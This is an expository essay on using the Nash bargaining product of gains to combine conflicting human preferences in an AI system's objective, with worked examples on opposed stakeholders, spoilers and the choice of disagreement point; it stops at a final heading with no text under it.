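# Nash bargaining as a way to combine human values when some people want opposite things

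## Combining preferences by multiplying gains

Nash bargaining is a rule for choosing one outcome for several people who rank the possible outcomes differently. Each person's gain is how much better an outcome is for them than what they would have if the group reached no agreement. The rule selects the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains. The mathematician John Nash devised it in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) to work out what two rational traders should each expect from a deal.

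An AI system that serves many people raises a similar problem, although its users don't negotiate with each other. Its developers must decide what one model should aim for when users disagree. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers reward the model for producing the kind that people prefer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes this as alignment with average preferences, which obscures legitimate differences between individuals and groups. Developers could instead model each group's preferences separately and combine them by an explicit rule. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists welfare and bargaining objectives as one current approach to conflicting groups. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) treats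 the Nash rule as one of several possible objectives for training a single policy that all parties share.

### Utilities, lotteries and the feasible set

A stakeholder is a person or group whose preferences go into the combination. Nash put preferences into numbers using a method from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. The method relies on lotteries, in which each possible outcome has a fixed probability. In Nash's example, a Mr Smith knows that a coin toss tomorrow will bring him either a Buick or a Cadillac. Suppose Mr Smith can rank all such prospects consistently (if he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C, and so on). Then he has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that he always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number.

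We can measure a person's utilities by assigning 0 to their worst outcome and 1 to their best. If they are indifferent between a middling outcome and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If u represents someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. Saying that an outcome is worth 7 to Ann and only 5 to Ben therefore means nothing without a reason for matching their two scales in a particular way. But if the difference in Ann's utility between A and B is twice the difference between B and C, it is still twice as large after her scale is changed.

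For two stakeholders, each available outcome is a point on a graph with one person's utility on each axis. A lottery between two outcomes lies on the straight line between their points, so the outcomes and lotteries together form a region with no gaps or dents (it is convex), called the feasible set. An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and the efficient outcomes lie along the region's upper right-hand edge.

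The last input is the disagreement point, d, which is the set of utilities the stakeholders would have without an agreement. With two traders, d is easy to identify because each keeps their own goods if they don't trade. For an AI acting on behalf of a whole population, there are several candidates for d, and the choice among them is contentious.

### Nash's four conditions and his formula

Nash considered only problems in which both people could gain. *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Anbarci and Sun, 2012) includes this condition in its definition of a bargaining problem, requiring some feasible outcome that gives each person strictly more than d does. The condition is easier to meet than it looks because lotteries count as outcomes. If two people want the same indivisible prize and neither gets it without an agreement, both gain in expectation by tossing a coin for it.

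Instead of defending a particular split, Nash listed properties that a solution ought to have. In modern statements there are four:

- Invariance to rescaling: replacing one person's u by au + b, and converting that person's disagreement utility in the same way, does not change which outcome wins. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, compare this to dividing a cake, where it should not matter whether someone weighs the slices in kilograms or pounds.
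- Pareto efficiency: no feasible outcome is better for both people than the winner.
- Symmetry: if the two people could swap places without altering the feasible set or the disagreement point, they receive equal utility. Nash meant this to express equal bargaining skill. In an AI's objective it is more naturally a demand for equal treatment.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: deleting outcomes that did not win, while d stays where it is, does not change the winner.

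Only one rule meets all four. Over the outcomes x that leave nobody below the disagreement point, it maximises the product of gains:

$$\max_x \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(u_i(x) - d_i\bigr) \quad \text{subject to } u_i(x) \ge d_i \text{ for every } i$$

The restriction is necessary because two losses multiply to a positive number.

Nash's proof for n = 2 starts by putting the disagreement point at (0, 0) and rescaling both utilities so that the outcome with the largest product is at (1, 1). The whole feasible set then lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, because if a feasible point lay above it, a lottery giving that point a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that has one side on that line and is symmetric about the line u₁ = u₂. If the whole square were feasible, the solution would be (1, 1) by symmetry and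 efficiency. The true feasible set is a part of the square that still contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) is also the solution there. By the invariance condition, undoing the rescaling doesn't change which outcome is chosen.

Critics have attacked the independence condition more than any other. Kapeller and Steinerberger trace the complaint to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa, and find no powerful argument in the condition's favour. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky pointed out in 1975 that the condition can also make somebody worse off when new possibilities are added. In one of Kapeller and Steinerberger's examples, the feasible set grows and the Nash solution moves from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule avoids this by giving people gains in proportion to the most each could have got.

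Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and where all gains are positive the ranking of outcomes stays the same:

$$\max_x \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\bigl(u_i(x) - d_i\bigr)$$

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that engineers know this method of multiplying gains as proportional fairness. Doubling one person's gain from 1 to 2 counts as much as doubling another's from 100 to 200.

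Dropping the symmetry condition allows unequal weights. The rule then maximises the product of the gains (uᵢ − dᵢ), each raised to a positive power wᵢ. *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights* calls these exponents bargaining powers, but they can also represent group sizes. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that the weighted solutions are exactly those produced by the unweighted rule when people are present in several copies. A group of two million can therefore enter as one stakeholder with twice the exponent of a group of one million. Weighted solutions can also arise without anyone choosing a bargaining rule. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies a generative model that developers repeatedly retrain on its own outputs, using several groups' preferences to decide which outputs to keep. Under some strong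 assumptions, the model settles on a mixture that is a weighted Nash solution.

### Bill and Jack

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap goods but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each good has a utility for each man, and the utility of a bundle is the sum of the utilities of the goods in it. At the disagreement point, both keep what they have.

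In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and receives goods worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him and receives goods worth 9, a gain of 5. The product of their gains is 60. Some alternatives show why this deal is the solution, and what happens if Jack restates his utilities in units one-twentieth the size, which multiplies all his numbers by 20.

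| Deal | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Product | Sum | Product, Jack × 20 | Sum, Jack × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's solution | 12 | 5 | 60 | 17 | 1,200 | 112 |
| Same, but Bill keeps the ball | 14 | 4 | 56 | 18 | 1,120 | 94 |
| Same, but Bill also gives the box | 8 | 6 | 48 | 14 | 960 | 128 |
| Same, but Jack keeps the knife | 6 | 7 | 42 | 13 | 840 | 146 |
| Jack gets everything | −12 | 10 | excluded | −2 | excluded | 188 |

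Every product grows twentyfold, so the deals stay in the same order. But the deal with the largest sum changes from the one in which Bill keeps the ball to the one in which Jack gets all nine goods, even though neither man's preferences have changed. Anyone who wants to add utilities must therefore first say which units are right.

Giving Bill more weight, or bargaining power, changes the result. With an exponent of 2 on his gain, Nash's deal scores 12² × 5 = 720 and the deal in which Bill keeps the ball scores 14² × 4 = 784, so he keeps the ball.

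### Why the rule appeals to designers of AI objectives

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether anyone can compare utilities between people. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contrasts Kenneth Arrow's 1951 claim that such comparison "has no meaning" with John Harsanyi's 1955 argument that it is meaningful and that society should add utilities up. The dispute matters in practice to someone writing an AI's objective, because people's choices can reveal how they rank outcomes and lotteries, but not how much a unit on one person's scale should count against a unit on another's. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) object to summing because it directly compares different groups' utilities, which is hard to justify in advance, and they contrast it with the Nash product. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative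 AI*, trace the invariance condition to the view that comparison between people is impossible.

People often recommend the rule as a good trade-off between fairness and efficiency. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) calls that description misleading, because a trade-off between the two assumes that people's utilities can be compared.

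The rule weighs people's utilities against each other. Near Nash's solution for Bill and Jack, a small change raises the product if one man's percentage gain exceeds the other's percentage loss, which makes one unit of Jack's utility worth 12/5 of a unit of Bill's. This exchange rate follows from the bargaining problem and requires no prior judgement about whose satisfaction is deeper. It usually changes if the disagreement point d changes.

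Some AI work doesn't subtract d. Both *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* and *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* define the Nash objective as the geometric mean of the parties' values, which is equivalent to setting everyone's disagreement point to zero. Multiplying one party's values by a positive constant still doesn't change which option wins, but adding a constant can, so a value of zero has to stand for something real.

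### Directly opposed stakeholders

Bill and Jack disagree about who should have the knife, but they still have plenty to offer each other. Two stakeholders are directly opposed when any change that raises one's expected utility lowers the other's, including a change from one lottery to another. Their utilities then satisfy u₂ = −au₁ + b for some positive a, so rescaling can turn one person's utilities into the negatives of the other's, as Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou observe in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*.

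Game theorists call such situations zero-sum. Abram Demski, in *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, thinks this is a poor name because the sum depends on arbitrary units. In his example, Alice and Bob each call heads or tails. Alice gets 100 if the calls match, and Bob gets 1 if they differ. The payoffs total 100 in one case and 1 in the other, but the players are still perfectly opposed. If we plot Alice's payoff against Bob's, all the outcomes lie on one straight line that slopes downwards, however we rescale the payoffs. Every point on that line is Pareto efficient, so requiring efficiency doesn't rule out any outcome.

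Two people can rank every outcome in opposite order without being directly opposed, because direct opposition also requires opposite preferences over lotteries. Suppose Ann ranks three outcomes A, B, C and Ben ranks them C, B, A. If A gives them utilities of (1, 0), C gives (0, 1) and B gives (0.9, 0.9), both much prefer B to a coin toss between A and C, so maximizing the product of gains can select a compromise. If B gives (0.5, 0.5) instead, both are indifferent between B and the coin toss, and they are directly opposed. All the outcomes then lie on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the disagreement point is also on that line, no outcome leaves both of them better off and Nash's theorem does not apply. In a larger group, one such pair is enough to make a gain for everybody impossible.

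Different rules for combining preferences can choose different outcomes. Stastny and colleagues describe a game in which two players get utilities of (4, 1) or (2, 2) if they coordinate and nothing if they fail. Adding utilities favours the first outcome, with a total of 5. The maximin rule, which chooses the outcome whose worst-off player has the highest utility, favours the second. The Nash rule, which multiplies the players' gains, favours a fair coin toss between the two. The toss gives expected utilities of (3, 1.5) and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either outcome alone.

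The choice of method matters more when stakeholders want opposite things. Utilitarians would put everyone's preferences on a common scale and add them, which lets the larger or more strongly affected side prevail. Supporters of maximin would protect whichever stakeholder would end up worst off. Others would exclude hostile preferences, such as a wish for someone else to suffer. Those who multiply gains have to find a disagreement point that both opponents can improve on. One proposal derives this point from the agreements that smaller groups of stakeholders would reach among themselves.

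## What the product of gains does when two stakeholders want opposite things

Suppose Ann and Ben are directly opposed, and we scale their utilities so that each person's worst outcome is 0 and best outcome is 1. Their utilities then add up to 1 in every outcome and every lottery. All of these are Pareto efficient, so the disagreement point determines which one Nash's rule picks. Calculations below without a named source are original applications of his formula.

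### The disagreement point decides the split

Write u for Ann's utility, so that Ben's is 1 − u. The rule maximises

$$(u - d_1)(1 - u - d_2)$$

The slope of this expression is 1 + d₁ − d₂ − 2u, which is zero when

$$u = \frac{1 + d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

The same result follows without calculus. The two gains always add up to 1 − d₁ − d₂, and two numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal. Ann and Ben therefore each get their disagreement utility plus half of what is left over.

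| Disagreement point | Left over to share | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.6 | (0.7, 0.3) |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 | (0.7, 0.3) |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | (0.6, 0.4) |

Only the difference between d₁ and d₂ affects the answer, which is why the second and third rows agree. We can get any split by choosing that difference. In the last row nothing is left over, so the rule returns the disagreement point, the only outcome that leaves neither person worse off.

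No outcome gives both people 0, as in the first row, because Ann's worst outcome is Ben's best. The point (0, 0) combines Ann's utility in one outcome with Ben's utility in another. If d is a real outcome, and Ann and Ben are opposed about it too, then d₁ and d₂ add up to 1 like every other pair of utilities, and the last row applies. A strike or a war would put d below the line, since both sides might prefer any of several settlements to fighting, but then they aren't directly opposed over everything that could happen. So when two people are completely opposed and the fallback is a real outcome, the normal result is the fallback itself.

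Research on where to put a public facility, such as a library, uses an artificial zero for utility. *FLIGHT* (2025) places people and the facility on a line from 0 to 1 and defines each person's utility as 1 minus their distance from the facility. Its Nash objective is the product of these utilities. Two people at opposite ends of the line have directly opposed preferences about the location. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (2025) points out that putting the facility at either end gives one of them zero utility, which makes the product zero, while the middle is optimal. According to *Nash Welfare and Facility Location* (2023), the midpoint between any two people on the line maximizes the product, and larger groups also have exactly one best location, with the product falling on either side of it. The rule works well here because a person gets zero utility only when they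 are a full unit from the facility, and nobody has to be that far away.

### When the outcome can't be a mixture

Two people can compromise only if there is an option between the ones they want. Suppose Ann wants a statue to stay in the town square, Ben wants it gone, and the council refuses to toss a coin. If we measure gains from each person's worst outcome, keeping the statue gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, and removing it gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. The product is 0 either way, so it can't be used to choose between the two options.

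A third option is to put a screen around the statue, with utilities of (0.01, 0.99). Ann hates this almost as much as removal, but it wins because its product is 0.0099. Any option that gives each person even a little utility beats both extremes, however lopsided it is. If no such option exists, the rule doesn't determine a choice.

The council might accept something other than a coin toss. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) note that outcomes can also be mixed by sharing time or money. For example, a public broadcaster can divide its airtime between languages, and a club can vary the times of its weekly meetings. Mathematically these are the same as lotteries, if people value half the airtime half as much as all of it. But Aziz and colleagues have frequent, low-stakes decisions in mind. For rare and important votes, they describe the traditional view that a single outcome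 is best and randomising is a second choice. This is a problem for the product of gains, because it may be unable to choose between the two sides' favourites on the same decisions where people are least willing to accept a lottery.

### A third person with a lot to gain

The next example uses the fallback of (0.6, 0.4) again and adds Cara, who would gain 100 from a project that makes no difference to Ann or Ben. The product of gains is 0 × 0 × 100 = 0 if the project goes ahead and 0 × 0 × 0 = 0 if it doesn't. The rule therefore ranks the two outcomes equally, even though the project makes Cara better off and nobody worse off.

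This violates the usual efficiency requirement, but it doesn't contradict Nash's theorem, which assumes that everyone can gain. It means that two people who want opposite things can stop the rule from working for a third person who has no conflict with either of them.

Cara does worse if the project has a side effect on Ann and Ben. Suppose it moves Ann from 0.6 to 0.61 and therefore Ben from 0.4 to 0.39. The ban on losses then excludes the project because of Ben's loss, however much Cara would gain.

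Zeros of this sort are familiar in the study of fair division. In *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020) give an example with three people and three indivisible goods. The first two people want only the first good, and the third person wants only the other two. One of the first two always gets nothing they want, so every allocation has a product of zero, even one that gives the third person's goods to people who have no use for them. Maximising the product, they write, "clearly fails to distinguish" good allocations from bad ones. A coin toss between the two rivals would solve that problem, but it would not help Ann and Ben, whose expected gains would still add up to zero.

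The failure is also abrupt. If the disagreement point drops slightly, to (0.599, 0.399), Ann and Ben can each gain 0.001. The product is then 0.001 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.0001 with the project and 0 without it, so Cara gets her project. She gets it whenever Ann and Ben can both gain, however little. It is hard to see why her claim should depend on a difference of one thousandth in what two other people would have had without an agreement.

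The usual fix, which Amanatidis and colleagues take from earlier work, is to first maximise the number of people with a positive gain, then maximise the product of those people's gains. This gives Cara her project, but it doesn't settle the council's choice about the statue, because each option satisfies one person completely. Fixes like this have drawbacks, which are best discussed with the case for keeping the rule.

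### Allowing people to lose

The ban on losses causes some of the trouble, but dropping it would still leave Ann and Ben with the fallback. If they start from a disagreement point on the line and Ann moves up by t, Ben moves down by t. The product of their gains is then −t², which is largest at t = 0, the fallback itself.

With two opposed pairs, the result is bizarre. If the second pair moves by s, the product for all four people is

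$$(t)(-t)(s)(-s) = t^2 s^2$$

The fallback, at t = s = 0, now has the lowest possible score. If each pair can move by up to 0.5 in either direction, the highest score is 0.0625, at the four corners where one member of each pair gets everything and the other gets nothing. These corners tie, so the rule doesn't determine which two people lose. Adding a third pair flips the sign of the product again, which gives the fallback the highest possible score. Whether the rule keeps the status quo or leaves half the population with nothing therefore depends on whether the number of opposed pairs is odd or even, which is indefensible.

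Maximizing the product also hurts Cara. Her gain g multiplies Ann and Ben's −t², so the product is positive when she loses and t isn't 0. If Ann gains 0.5, Ben loses 0.5 and Cara loses 100, the outcome scores 25, while any outcome in which Cara gains scores at most 0.

### Dividing good and bad things together

Sometimes a group can't avoid losses. Housemates have to divide chores, and partners who dissolve a business have to divide its debts along with its assets. In *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) worked out what happens to the product of gains in such cases. "Manna" is the economists' term for a collection of things that comes from outside a group and that the group has to share. Each person's utility is set to zero at the point where they have no share of the manna.

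The proposed solution is the competitive division. Everyone starts with the same budget of artificial money, which is negative if the group is mostly sharing out burdens. Prices then adjust, with negative prices for chores, until the bundles people choose use up exactly what there is to divide. The theorem assumes that utilities are continuous and concave, and that doubling a bundle doubles its utility. Under these conditions, every problem belongs to one of three types.

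In a positive problem, some division gives positive utility to everyone who could benefit and zero to the rest. The competitive division then maximises the product of utilities among those who can benefit, which determines each person's utility uniquely. In a negative problem, no division keeps everyone at zero or above. A competitive division then leaves everyone below zero, at a critical point of the product of their losses along the efficient frontier, and there may be many such points. In a null problem, the borderline case, zero for everyone is efficient and is the only competitive result. Competitive division therefore never leaves one person above zero and another below it.

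In one numerical example, two people share three divisible items. The first two are burdens, worth −1 and −3 to one person and −2 and −1 to the other. Both people value the third item equally, and the type of problem depends on that value.

| Value of third item | Type of problem | Competitive utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Positive | (1, 1) |
| 3 | Positive | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | Null | (0, 0) |
| −1 | Negative | (−1, −2), (−1.5, −1.5), (−2, −1) and (−2.5, −0.83) |

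From the four results in the last row, Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the largest product of losses, which is (−1.5, −1.5). They offer this as a natural choice and don't give a specific ethical argument for it. They also note a fatal flaw in minimising the product of losses, though that may sound more humane. The product is smallest when somebody's loss is zero, so one person could carry all three burdens, with utilities of (0, −4). Similarly, if we measure how far Ann and Ben each fall short of their best outcome and minimise the product of those shortfalls, one of them gets everything.

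The theorem helps less with direct opposition than it might seem to, because people in these problems care only about their own shares. Another example in the same work has two items, which one person values at 1 and −2 and the other at −2 and 1. Their tastes are opposite but don't conflict, because each person can take the item they like and end up with 1. Two people can't split a statue in a public square this way, because both have to live with the same outcome. When that is the case and the fallback is one of the outcomes they are opposed about, their problem is always of the null type. For the housemates, a null problem is a coincidence that occurs in the table only when the third item is worth exactly 2.

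### Ninety-nine people against one

Numbers matter to the rule only if the disagreement point lets them. Let x be a policy that can take any value from 0 to 1. Ninety-nine people want it high and have utility x. The hundredth is a spoiler, who sincerely wants the reverse of what the others want, and has utility 1 − x. If everyone's zero is their own worst outcome, the rule maximises

$$x^{99}(1 - x)$$

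Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives 99/x = 1/(1 − x), so x = 0.99. The ninety-nine get 0.99 each and the spoiler gets 0.01. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* includes the same arrangement, with all but one person at one end of a line and one at the other. As the group grows, the geometric mean (the average that corresponds to the product) approaches 1, the value it would have if everyone were completely satisfied.

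Now suppose the disagreement point is the status quo, x = 0.1. Any increase hurts the spoiler and any decrease hurts the other ninety-nine, so the policy stays at 0.1, even if one side had eight billion people. The spoiler has a veto, but so do the ninety-nine. If the status quo were 0.99, the same rule would protect them from the spoiler.

The spoiler still has an effective veto when the disagreement point is slightly below the line. Suppose that failing to agree would leave everyone 0.01 worse off than the status quo, so that disagreement gives the ninety-nine 0.09 each and the spoiler 0.89. There is now a surplus of 0.02 to share. The ninety-nine get 99% of it, but because the surplus is so small, x rises only from 0.1 in the status quo to 0.1098.

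Which of the two zeros is right depends on what people are entitled to, which the formula doesn't determine. In this example, the choice makes a difference of 0.89 to each of ninety-nine people.

### Two blocs and a 90/10 lottery

The same calculation applies to a choice between two fixed options. Suppose 90% of people want A, 10% want B, and each person's zero is the option they don't want. A lottery that gives A with probability p is worth p to each member of the larger bloc and 1 − p to each member of the smaller. For a hundred people, the logarithm of the product is

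$$90 \log p + 10 \log(1 - p)$$

The product of gains is largest when 90/p = 10/(1 − p). Multiplying out gives 90 − 90p = 10p, so p = 0.9. In general, the rule gives a bloc containing a fraction f of the people its favourite outcome with probability f.

The geometric mean of everyone's utility shows how the rule ranks other lotteries.

| Chance of A | Utility for the 90% | Utility for the 10% | Geometric mean |
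|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.696 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.722 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.625 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.501 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A 99.9% chance of what the great majority wants scores about the same as a coin toss, and a 100% chance scores zero. Adding up utilities on these scales would choose A with certainty, while the maximin rule would choose the coin toss.

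The lottery also depends on who counts as a stakeholder. If a designer treats each bloc as a single party, as one might with two nations or two religions, p falls to 0.5 unless the exponents reflect the blocs' sizes.

A respectable argument for the proportional result is that a group with identical preferences should have influence in proportion to its size. Aziz and colleagues apply this test where people either like or dislike each outcome. If 10% of people agree, they should like the outcome at least 10% of the time. The product of utilities passes this test and some stricter ones. The rule that picks the most widely liked outcome fails because it can leave minorities with nothing they like. Their egalitarian rule, which gives priority to the worst-off, also fails because it counts a large group of identical people as one person. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) reports a similar guarantee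 for money. If α% of people all approve of some project, then under the product rule, the share of the budget spent on projects a member approves of averages at least α% across that group.

*Funding Public Projects* also connects the product to the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers who want their money to grow as fast as possible over many bets. Suppose a gambler must bet all their money on each of a series of two-horse races, and thinks horse A has a 90% chance of winning each one. Betting it all on A leads to ruin the first time B wins. The Kelly bet is 90% on A and 10% on B. In the group's decision, each person corresponds to a possible race result, and leaving a person with nothing corresponds to ruin.

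The analogy also shows what is questionable about the lottery. A gambler has good reason to give up almost anything to avoid ruin, because no later bet can recover the loss. If a group is deciding something once, a 90/10 lottery carries a one-in-ten chance that ninety people get their worst outcome so that ten can have their best. The odds also don't reflect how much either side has at stake. The smaller bloc's chance stays at 10% whether A would kill its members or merely annoy them, because rescaling their utilities doesn't change the result.

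Aziz and colleagues also find that people can sometimes do better under the product rule by lying about what they like. This problem doesn't arise with only two options, because someone who wants A can only lower the chance of A by claiming to like B or both.

### A state that is worst for everyone

If neither the status quo nor each person's private worst outcome will do, we might look for one real state of the world that everybody agrees is terrible. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura took this approach in 1979, when they turned Nash's bargaining solution into a way for a society to rank its options. Their version requires an origin, a state that is worse for everyone than any of the alternatives. Society then ranks the alternatives by the product of people's gains over the origin. These gains are all positive, so the zeros and negative numbers above cannot occur.

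A single person can make it impossible to find an origin that is worst for everyone. If someone's preferences are the exact reverse of Ann's, the state that is worst for Ann is best for that person, so no state is worst for both. Even human extinction fails as an origin if one person sincerely wants it more than anything else.

Using the origin anyway is dangerous, because the rule can then recommend a state that we picked for being a catastrophe. In the example with ninety-nine people and a spoiler, the worst state for the ninety-nine is x = 0. With that as the disagreement point, every increase in x is a loss for the spoiler, so the ban on losses excludes every increase and the rule selects x = 0. This wouldn't happen with a spoiler who hates their neighbours but also fears pain. They would rank a world of universal agony last, as everybody else does, and that world could serve as the origin.

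Even when an origin exists, people close to it have an enormous influence. In *Bentham or Nash?*, a reply to Kaneko and Nakamura, Ng (1981) objects that a minute change for someone with very low welfare, perhaps one they could hardly perceive, might outweigh enormous changes for others. The spoiler is in that position when everyone's zero is their own worst outcome. Moving x from 0.99 to 0.999 would give ninety-nine people 0.009 each and take 0.009 from the spoiler, but it would cut the product by about three-quarters because the spoiler's utility would fall to a tenth of what it was. Ng was thinking of people who are badly off, but the product gives the same protection to someone whose utility is low only because other people are doing well.

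### The consensus spoiler

In an online exchange with Demski about comparing utilities, a commenter imagined a "consensus spoiler" who wants the opposite of whatever everyone else wants. If the spoiler joins a community of 100 people who agree that some states are better than others, no change can benefit someone without harming someone else. The commenter concluded that the community of 101 could not form a choice function, a rule for deciding on behalf of its members.

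Demski replied that the opposite is true, because if no change improves things for everyone, then every outcome is Pareto efficient, and a rule that must respect efficiency may choose any of them. Demski also thought the spoiler only needs preferences opposite to those of any one member, not the whole community.

The commenter still worried that the community might have to be indifferent between all outcomes, and that if one member were a murderer who wanted to kill as many people as possible, efficiency might forbid the others from interfering. Demski answered that efficiency requires a rule to prefer any change that helps somebody and hurts nobody, but the rule may prefer other changes as well. It can oppose the murderer, so long as murder isn't an improvement for everyone.

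The commenter did find a gap in the simpler version of the spoiler. If the member whose preferences the spoiler reverses is indifferent between two outcomes, the spoiler is too, and one of the outcomes may still be better for other people. Cara's project is an example. Efficiency requires the project to go ahead, but the product of gains doesn't, because two of the gains are zero and the product is therefore zero either way.

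Demski conceded that the spoiler gives some reason to doubt efficiency as a requirement. People usually regard efficiency as the minimum requirement for a rule, but it prevents a group from counting anyone's preferences negatively, which may be too strict in extreme cases. Demski saw no reason for a group forming a coalition to let the spoiler in, and thought that giving the spoiler's preferences zero weight would probably be enough.

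## Choosing the outcome that counts as no agreement

The users of an AI aren't negotiating, so nothing in particular happens if they "fail to agree", and somebody has to choose a disagreement point for them. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) faces the same problem with bargaining between moral theories, and concludes that we should simply pick a point that makes the bargaining rule give satisfactory answers.

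The choice of no-agreement outcome matters even when people's goals aren't directly opposed. Suppose two people with different worldviews share a charitable fund. One cares about suffering everywhere, in proportion to how much there is, and the other cares only about their local area.

| Gains measured from | Option A | Option B | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The status quo | (2, 10) | (4, 6) | 20 | 24 |
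| The worst possible outcome | (10,002, 12) | (10,004, 8) | 120,024 | 80,032 |

B wins when the baseline is the status quo, but A wins when it is the worst outcome, even though the options are the same. The worst outcome is 10,000 below the status quo for the first worldview and only 2 below it for the second. Measured from the worst outcome, moving from A to B raises the first worldview's gain by 0.02% and cuts the second's by a third. In general, people lose influence as their disagreement utility falls, so a catastrophic baseline gives the least influence to those who would mind the catastrophe most.

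### The status quo, separate budgets and an empty world

The status quo is the closest match to Nash's example, in which traders who fail to agree keep their goods. One directly opposed stakeholder can block any departure from it, as the spoiler did when the policy stayed at 0.1 against the wishes of ninety-nine others. Even a stakeholder who isn't hostile but is content with how things are going has little to gain from a deal and can hold out for favourable terms. A designer must also decide whether "status quo" means the world as it stands or the course it would take without the AI, and a spoiler benefits from whichever is worse for everybody else.

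Another option is to give each stakeholder an equal share of the resources to spend as they like if they can't agree. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built the *Moral Parliament Tool* to simulate worldviews deciding together how to allocate charitable money, including by Nash bargaining. When each worldview kept its own share of the budget by default, the developers found few compromises. Most worldviews had a project that suited them well, and nearly any joint plan left at least one worldview worse off than if it had spent its share on its own project. Compromises did appear when the developers measured gains from a neutral zero instead, but many worldviews would have preferred their own share. A split could also be the final answer instead of the fallback. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses donors who divide their giving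 between charities in proportion to their confidence in the moral views that recommend each one, and notes that some philanthropists already do something similar.

Separate budgets are less attractive when people want opposite things, because they can spend the money undoing each other's work. Suppose Ann pays for a campaign to keep the statue and Ben pays for one to remove it. If they also care about other things, both might gain by cancelling the campaigns and buying those instead. If they are directly opposed about everything the money can do, the split is already efficient, so Nash bargaining keeps it.

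If the disagreement point is a world without people, the rule leaves the world empty when even one person would rather nobody existed. This disagreement point otherwise looks promising, because most of us prefer almost any future to it. Antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring people into existence, might sincerely rank an empty world first, without any malice. The risk of an empty world is one motive for the recursive proposal that builds the disagreement point from agreements among smaller groups.

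### Starting from the worst

One option is to use each person's maximin payoff as the baseline, meaning the most they could secure if everyone else tried to make things as bad as possible for them. Almost every outcome is better than this, which leaves plenty of room for agreement, and nobody can end up with less than they could have secured alone. But in a large population, that guarantee offers very little protection. Alice's maximin payoff is the most she could secure if billions of people devoted themselves to making her life as bad as possible, and such a life is probably worse for her than not existing.

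For someone who can't resist, the maximin payoff is roughly that of the worst outcome available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider an "anti-utopia" disagreement point, which gives every party its own worst outcome. For Ann and Ben, this is the (0, 0) that led to an even split.

An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows a weakness of this baseline. A grant-maker is unsure whether all animals matter morally or only humans do, and receives four applications.

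| Application | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Proposing the rat experiment reduces the influence of the theory that finds it appalling, although it should make no difference because neither theory would fund it. Suppose the grant-maker finds the two theories equally plausible. Without the experiment, the worst values are 10 and 0, and the disease project wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. With the experiment, the worst values are −50 and 0. The disease project then scores 65 × 9 = 585 and loses to cash, which scores 60 × 10 = 600.

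Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest looking for each party's worst outcome only among the Pareto efficient options. That removes the rat experiment, because both theories rank the disease project above it. It wouldn't remove an atrocity that one stakeholder sincerely wants more than anything else. The atrocity is Pareto efficient because any alternative makes that stakeholder worse off, so it would still lower everyone else's baseline.

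A single state that is worst for everyone, like Kaneko and Nakamura's origin, has the same weakness as an empty world.

### Nash's threat game

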